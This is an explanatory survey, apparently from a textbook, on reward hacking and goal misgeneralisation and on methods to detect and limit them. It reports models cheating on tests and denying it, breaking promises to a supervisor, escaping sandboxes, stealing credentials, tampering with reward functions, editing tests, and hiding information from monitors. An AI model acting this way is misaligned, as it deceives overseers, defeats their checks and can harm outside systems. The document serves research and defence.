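In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it. Rogero recounts that in the same month, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

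The most recent rates come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of the models tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan (2026) announced a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a slightly different list of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The company also does private testing for AI developers, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself.

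Other recent models did far worse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is almost 80 times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. These differences probably come more from how developers trained the models than from how capable the models are.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up, because an agent may have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If the opportunities were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

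## What the trained agent ends up pursuing

A cheating rate describes a model's behavior but doesn't identify its goal. An agent may pursue the intended goal, something that always accompanied that goal in training, or the reward itself, and it can earn the same rewards in each case.

Suppose the robot on the five squares gets a reward of 10 for reaching a charger, which is on square 4 in every training episode. A robot that heads for the charger and a robot that just moves right both get a return of 7.29, so training does not favor either one. If the designer then puts the charger on square 1 and starts the robot on square 2, the first robot steps left and gets 10, while the second walks away from the charger and gets nothing. A third robot, which pursues the reward itself, would also step left. It would behave differently from the first only if it could get the reward without reaching the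 charger, for example by pressing a button.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a test like this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matched the intended goal. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

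The researchers then put the coin in random places. The CoinRun agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which scored well on its reward but failed at the designers' goal, the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on.

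The failure also differs from incompetence, since an agent that had only memorised a route would get lost. Langosco and colleagues separated the two cases by comparing how probable a path is for an agent heading for some goal and for a simple rule with no goal. On a small grid, simulated paths to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 6.7% for paths from a policy that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

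A correct reward does not prevent this. PPO makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, and in training the same actions led both to the coin and to the right-hand end. Which goal the agent learns then depends partly on which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues identify two preconditions for the failure: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and something must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. Most real tasks probably meet both, although that does not guarantee the failure.

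The 100,000 levels already varied, but not in the position of the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But a designer has to know which feature to vary. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right-hand corner kept using that location as a guide unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

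The CoinRun agent's behavior and its critic's estimates did not reflect one consistent wrong goal. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But its critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

Sometimes training does not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training reward equally well.

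### The argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by policy gradients usually will not come to pursue reward for its own sake. In REINFORCE, the reward sets the size and direction of an update, but the policy does not need to represent the reward. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no established tendency to seek button presses. Pressing the button itself would also make the robot care less about rubbish, which conflicts with its present goal.

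Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes, but people do not make that their main aim. Proofs that an algorithm converges to the best policy, such as Watkins and Dayan's, don't show that trained agents will seek reward either, because they apply only if the agent tries every action again and again. A person who never tries a drug, for example, does not learn to seek it, however rewarding it would be.

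Despite its broad title, Turner's argument covers only model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner accepts that an idealised agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward would pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

In a later reply, Turner withdrew one of the essay's arguments, which assumed that an agent would form its goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason about reward during training, and a successful outcome can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

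The reply separates reward optimisation from the cheating that testers usually see. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but it has not changed the reward signal. Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model, step by step, to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

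That is good evidence that tampering was rare, but weak evidence about motives. A model that aims for high scores would not need to tamper if it could get them in other ways. Turner also acknowledges that nobody knows how to reliably determine why a model took a particular action.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

One way to learn about a model's aims is to change what it believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, will reward.

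1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They also describe the reverse.
2. A language model expands each description into about 9,000 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model under test trains on the first set of documents, and another copy trains on the second.
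4. Both copies do the same programming tasks. If the copies follow the grader, they will use different quotation marks.

The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer but not how AI models behave, so the model has no described behaviour to imitate. The two preferences have to conflict, because otherwise a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but some models recognise that as a test and adjust their answers.

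Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. It mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users or the leadership. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed much less from version to version, so the trend wasn't just a growing tendency to act on whatever the documents contained.

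The researchers also tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, but multiplied those odds by about 68 for the late version. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so its honesty in the last column seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

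The grader's preference influenced models' coding style more after they learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to edit the tests that checked their code. On a set of short programming tasks, the grader's preference shifted the coding style of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

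The evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in ways other than the intended belief. The training recipe needed many adjustments before it worked, so finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the recipe failed.

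The results also don't refute Turner. The method can't distinguish a model that pursues a good grade for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Breaking a promise to finish a task is also different from tampering with the reward. But the results show that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader against its developers' wishes.

### Cheating that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained only to write insecure code also began to lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to Rogero, learning to cheat greatly increased rates of other misbehaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

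Ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Such a model would look safe to a tester who only chatted with it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that misalignment rose when a model began to hack its reward, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with a method called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding an instruction to write the test answers directly into the program. The model still learns that the shortcut earns reward, but it is following instructions when it takes it. Without the instruction, each rewarded shortcut also reinforces acting against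 what the user wants, which could carry over to other situations. This explanation is plausible, but researchers do not yet understand well why the method works.

*Shallow Beliefs* found that models trained with prompts that permitted reward hacking were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. The paper also tested whether a model could learn from synthetic documents that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but this did not protect it from misalignment. A general belief that cheating is acceptable therefore seems to protect a model less well than permission in the training prompt.

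The permission can also leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, and this could happen even when the prompt had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, as they probably do in commercial reinforcement learning.

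Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in two other remedies. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and ordinary helpful answers the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in fewer than 0.4% of standard tests, but in 22.3% of cases when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Training on up to 10,000 helpful answers after the insecure code did not remove the effect. These small experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

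### A model trained on 80 faulty environments

In August 2026 Anthropic researchers tested what large-scale reinforcement learning does when many of its tasks can be hacked. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. Hackable tasks also occur in practice. A review that Anthropic began in April 2026 found problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it was using, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026).

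The model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong drive to get a high score. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

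The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) notes that the model refused ordinary users' harmful requests, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it its answer would be graded and making the grader visible.

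Of the three possible goals, pursuit of reward fits this model best, at least within a single task. The model was willing to change the reward function itself, which makes it closer than o3 to the reward optimiser that Turner predicted would not arise spontaneously. To meet Turner's full definition, it would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Anthropic picked the environments because they were hackable, so the model is better evidence of what reward hacking can cause than of what normal training causes.

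Qi and colleagues suggest that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents in which models attacked real systems during security tests. Anthropic investigated its own incidents and did not identify a single root cause. In its findings, published in September 2026, it also concluded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

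## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking increases the reward an agent earns, so developers cannot detect it from the reward alone. They also need to observe the agent's behavior and track a second measure that is closer to the intended goal and is not used in training.

### Logging the goal beside the reward

Suppose the parcel robot is again trained with the reward that ignores the parcel, and the designer inspects 100 runs at each of four points in training to count the parcels that arrive. The designer logs these counts with the average return, but the robot never trains on them.

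| Episodes of training | Average return | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 35% |
| 300 | 5.4 | 60% |
| 600 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 4% |

At first the robot is learning to reach square 4, and its return and deliveries both rise. Then it finds that leaving the parcel behind saves a step, and its return keeps climbing while deliveries collapse. The training run would look successful if the designer tracked only the return. The designer can also see from the log that the problem starts somewhere between episodes 300 and 600.

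With 100 inspected runs, chance shifts each percentage by about 5 points, so the fall from 60% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting rare faults takes more inspections. If the robot cheated in 1% of runs, 100 inspections would have a 37% chance of finding no cheating.

A separate measure of performance can reveal reward hacking only while it has no influence on training. A designer who trains fifty robots and keeps the one with the most deliveries has already begun to optimise the delivery count, so it helps to hold back some checks until the final robot has been chosen.

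When an agent can get a good result improperly, a person or a program has to read the record of what it did as well as count its results. The tests for a software repair, for example, check only the finished code, so a repair copied from the internet passes as easily as one the agent wrote itself.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Veritas* (2026) describes an agent that writes "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. A reviewer who reads only the agent's messages will believe it, because the error is visible only in the booking database.

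Alibaba's Qwen team describes a different weakness in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team trained models to build web pages, with another language model as the judge. When the judge was given only source code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge given recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page did not reward length in this way.

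A judge can also rank models accurately but misjudge individual answers. On 671 web tasks, the Qwen team's judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and a reward has to be accurate for individual answers.

Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide its reasons, because it loses reward only for what the monitor notices.

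### Closing the loopholes

Coding agents often train on repairs programmers have already made to public software. The agent receives the project from before the repair and must write its own repair that passes the tests. Sometimes the original solution is still on the machine. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which agents recovered existing solutions from leftover copies, archives and caches. On a set of tasks called CodeWorld, they did this in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers then removed the leaks and protected the test files.

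Other projects closed similar gaps. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) disabled Git commands and hid the folder where Git records a project's history. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark, treats everything the agent writes as untrusted. It rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected answers or write the score. It also alters public tests so that memorised answers fail, for example by changing the balances in tests for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

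Blocking a trick removes the reward for it, though the agent may keep trying. *FrogNano* (2026) reports confirmed cheating attempts in 2% to 3% of runs by a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, most often attempts to weaken a test. The surrounding software blocked all of them, and they did not become more common as the agent's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. This is what one would expect if cheating earned no reward.

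A stronger agent may also find openings that its developers did not foresee. Before training an earlier coding model, the Qwen team removed each project's links to its online copy and any record of later changes. In training runs without further protection, the agent still learned to recover the answers with Git commands as it became more capable. It tried to reconnect the project to its online copy or download the project again.

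Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team could not cut off access. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined the project's web address with a download tool, and told the agent that the action was forbidden. With the blocker, the agent learned to work on problems for longer, and its average run grew from 50 to 130 turns. The team then read records of the runs and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

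A rule like this covers only the ways of cheating that its designers thought of. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team closed the known leaks and then examined another model's runs. The model passed the tests in 60% of runs overall. It passed only 41% of the time when it tampered with the scoring program, so tampering no longer helped. But in the 4% of runs where it retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time.

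The team added a monitor that checks the whole record of each run against a list of suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix on the web, and lowers the reward if it finds one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent runs and adds new tricks to the list.

The table shows results on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in public software. A clean pass is one in which the monitor found nothing suspicious.

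| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests on all three benchmarks but solved fewer problems cleanly. A developer who compared only pass rates would have picked the wrong model. However, the same monitor was used in both training and evaluation, so any solution that used a trick missing from its list was counted as clean. A separate reviewer would have been a stronger check.

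The Qwen team concludes that no single check is enough. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what a user wants. A language model can judge more of it at low cost, but a model in training learns to exploit the judge. Human experts judge well and are hard to fool, but they are too expensive to use for millions of runs. The team therefore combines several checks and rebuilds them as its models improve.

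The paper also claims that continued optimisation inevitably leads to reward hacking, which goes further than the theorem it cites from Skalse and colleagues. The advice holds without that claim, since the Qwen team kept seeing new hacks as its models improved. When a developer cannot close a loophole, inoculation prompting may at least limit how far the cheating spreads.

### Penalising departures from familiar behaviour

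Early stopping limits optimisation by ending training. *Correlated Proxies* lets training continue but penalises the agent for departing from a base policy, an existing way of acting that the designer finds acceptable. For traffic, the base policy could be a model of ordinary human driving.

Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Under the paper's definition, a reward is therefore a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

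The self-driving car that stopped on the highway ramp fits this definition. It earned a high proxy reward there, but human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and commuting time did not cover that situation. The proxy remains informative for an agent that stays near the base policy's usual situations.

The paper turns this into a guarantee. Each gain below is the improvement over the base policy, divided by the reward's standard deviation under that policy.

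gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. One squares the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair, divides by the base policy's share, adds up the results over all pairs, and subtracts 1. χ² is zero when the shares are identical.

For example, the cleaning robot from the discussion of Goodhart's law starts by splitting its time equally. With this starting policy as the base policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.33.

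| Time in attic, kitchen and idle | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward per hour | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds, one third, none | 0.67 | At least +0.17 | +0.33 |
| All in the attic | 2 | No worse than −0.43 | −0.33 |

The robot is guaranteed to improve by giving up idleness, but not by moving entirely to the attic. If it maximises the proxy gain minus the penalty, it spends 68% of its time in the attic and 32% in the kitchen. It then earns a true reward of 1.64 per hour, close to the highest value on its path, 1.67, and well above the 1.00 it would earn without the penalty.

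Developers of language models already use a related penalty, the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, but it compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ over long horizons. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step had similar action probabilities, yet it pushed the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

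χ² also penalizes visits more heavily than the KL divergence does when the base policy rarely reaches the state. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy does, each visit adds about 100 to χ², but only log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence.

Counting visits to every possible traffic jam is infeasible, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the situations the new policy visits from those the other policy visits. The network's confidence gives an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each situation. The agent's reward is the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with this estimate, and PPO trains the new policy on this reward.

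The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues. Each number below is the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) | Watering tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
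| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tested |

Without a penalty for departing from the base policy, the agent did much worse than that policy on every task. With a penalty on visits, it beat the base policy every time, while a penalty on actions made almost no difference for COVID-19 or insulin. Staying close to the base policy also limited how well the agent could do. On the COVID-19 task, it scored −2.65 when trained on the true reward, but no better than −10.24 with any penalty.

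The comparison also makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers reported each penalty at the strength that did best on the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Their method trains the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of these rewards. If g is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the worst case has an exact formula:

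worst-case gain in true reward = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The formula gives +0.33 when the cleaning robot stops idling and −0.33 when it moves entirely to the attic. Both values equal the actual changes, because the true reward in this example is as bad as the correlation allows. A robot that maximised the formula would stop at the peak.

The method got better worst-case results than the earlier penalty in the same five kinds of task and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose r by searching for the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, so a designer can't rely on one standard setting.

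The formula isn't useful for situations that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In theory the agent should avoid these situations entirely, but the network that compares visits was sometimes inaccurate, and some trained policies went there anyway. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the average rewards and reported separately how common such visits were. Training the comparison network for longer made these visits much rarer.

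Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which part of the proxy is most dangerous. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were missing during training.

### Penalising known tricks

If the designer already knows how the agent cheats, a direct penalty is simpler. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 5 × 5 room with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the squares that look clean. The robot is meant to carry dirt to the bin, but it can also cover the dirt with a rug.

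A DQN agent trained on the sensor's count for 500 episodes reached 23 out of 24 without delivering any dirt. Osei then added a penalty of 2 whenever the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. After 800 episodes, the new agent also reached 23 on the sensor, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches.

In this room, the penalised events account for the whole difference between the sensor and the truth. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so

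sensor gain = deliveries + penalised events

The trained robot's last run fits this, with a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries and one undelivered patch. If a designer ended each episode after at most one penalised event, deliveries could never fall more than one short of the sensor gain. Osei proved this limit but did not train an agent with episodes that ended this way.

The equation holds because Osei designed the room and knew every way to fool the sensor. The penalty does not fully explain the result, because the agent also learned from recorded demonstrations of genuine deliveries, which filled half of each training batch. The test used only one layout of the room.

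### Discounting doubtful rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable. One sign of unreliability is that several Q-networks, each with a different random initialization, disagree about an action's value, which suggests that the agent has little experience of that action. Another is that the people who score the action disagree with each other.

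Suppose three people score one action 5, 5 and 5 and another 2, 9 and 4. Both average 5, but the second counts for less in training, so the agent has less reason to pursue it. In tests with scores from simulated people, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents than with the comparison methods, which included DQN and PPO. Safety violations stayed near zero even when the scores contained 10% to 30% random noise.

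The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. This is plausible for unfamiliar situations, but many of the cases in earlier sections involved no uncertainty. The CoastRunners game awarded its points consistently, and people who saw the claw in front of the object could all have agreed that the claw was grasping it. The method would barely reduce the mistaken reward in cases like these.

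### Asking whether an experience would change the agent for the worse

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that checks each surprising experience before the agent learns from it. The agent has a replay buffer, like DQN, and a learned model that predicts rewards. An experience counts as surprising when its actual reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount.

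1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience in its buffer and one without.
2. It plays out the two resulting policies and scores them with the original agent's own reward model and value estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the new experience if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

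In one test, the agent should push a box up, but a tile at the bottom of the grid gives a faulty reward of 5. An agent that learns from the tile keeps returning to it and pushes the box down. Before learning from the tile, the agent has already learned that moving the box up is good, so it gives this behavior a low score and rejects the experience. When collecting the faulty reward did not interfere with the box, the method accepted every experience, so it does not reject rewards just because they are large.

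Across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs per task, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The ordinary agents all hacked their rewards. An agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so the method did more than keep the agent from changing.

The protection depends on how accurate the agent's own estimate of return is. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε. If ε is 3, for example, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 6. The bound applies to each decision separately, so it does not rule out a series of small losses.

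The agent also needs some initial experience without hacking, or it will learn to value the hack. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faulty rewards.

Scoring the two copies requires predicting what their actions lead to, so the safeguard needs a model even though the learning method is model-free. Most of the tests used the real simulator for these predictions. In a task about watering tomatoes, a bucket made every plant look watered, and the safeguard worked only with a model that tracked the plants' real condition. Each check also requires briefly training and testing two extra agents.

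### Optimising one step at a time

In some reward hacks, the agent takes an early action that makes a later reward easier to get. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for such preparation. The agent maximises only the reward for its current action, as if γ were 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

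Without this approval, a robot on square 0 would earn nothing for moving in either direction, so it would have no reason to go right. The approval accounts for the later consequences of a move, which the robot itself ignores. Ordinary training would work badly with such a reward, because an agent that adds up approvals may loop through promising states, like the fruit-picking robot that stayed on its ladder. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to loop, because it doesn't count future approvals.

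In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program then earns 0.6, while trivial tests also earn 0.9 but the program then earns 1.0.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
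|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with all the reward that follows, so it favours trivial ones. MONA credits them only with their immediate reward, which gives trivial tests no advantage. In the experiment, where both methods used the same rewards, ordinary training produced trivial tests. It earned more of the observed reward than MONA but did worse on high-quality tests kept out of training.

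In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap didn't change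 its score.

The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still used hints. It seems to have had a tendency to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, earning 1 for each, minus 0.01 per step. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the intended route earns 0.9 and the trick earns 1.7. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned the trick, and the one-step agent did not. When the approval was unreliable, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but a range of horizons still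 allowed it to learn the task without learning the trick.

The overseer must judge whether a plan looks good without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes instead, by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the copy's score as the approval. The model soon learned to pass hints to the copy. An ordinary critic would probably cause the same problem, because it also learns from outcomes.

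MONA does not prevent hacks that take one step. The programming model could still write the expected test answers directly into its program, and a chatbot could still flatter its users. The agent also has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is.

The main drawback of MONA is that it limits the agent's ability, because the agent learns only plans that the overseer can recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended better monitoring, not MONA, for the systems of 2025. They developed MONA for later systems whose plans people might be unable to judge.

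### What each method needs in advance

Each of these methods replaces a complete description of the goal with something easier to supply, and each fails differently when that substitute is missing or wrong.

| Method | What the designer must supply | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | A better measure of the goal, even if it is too expensive for training | The fault stays hidden |
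| Blocked loopholes and behaviour monitor | An up-to-date list of tricks | New tricks earn full reward |
| Penalty for leaving the base policy, including the robust version | An acceptable policy and an estimate of r | Too high an r permits hacking, and too low an r prevents improvement |
| Constrained training | Every way to fool the proxy | The agent uses the one left out |
| Discounting doubtful rewards | Visible doubt wherever the reward is wrong | Confident errors pass through |
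| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Experience without hacking and a way to predict the results of actions | The agent accepts hacks as progress or rejects real progress |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step before seeing its result | The agent learns the overseer's mistakes |
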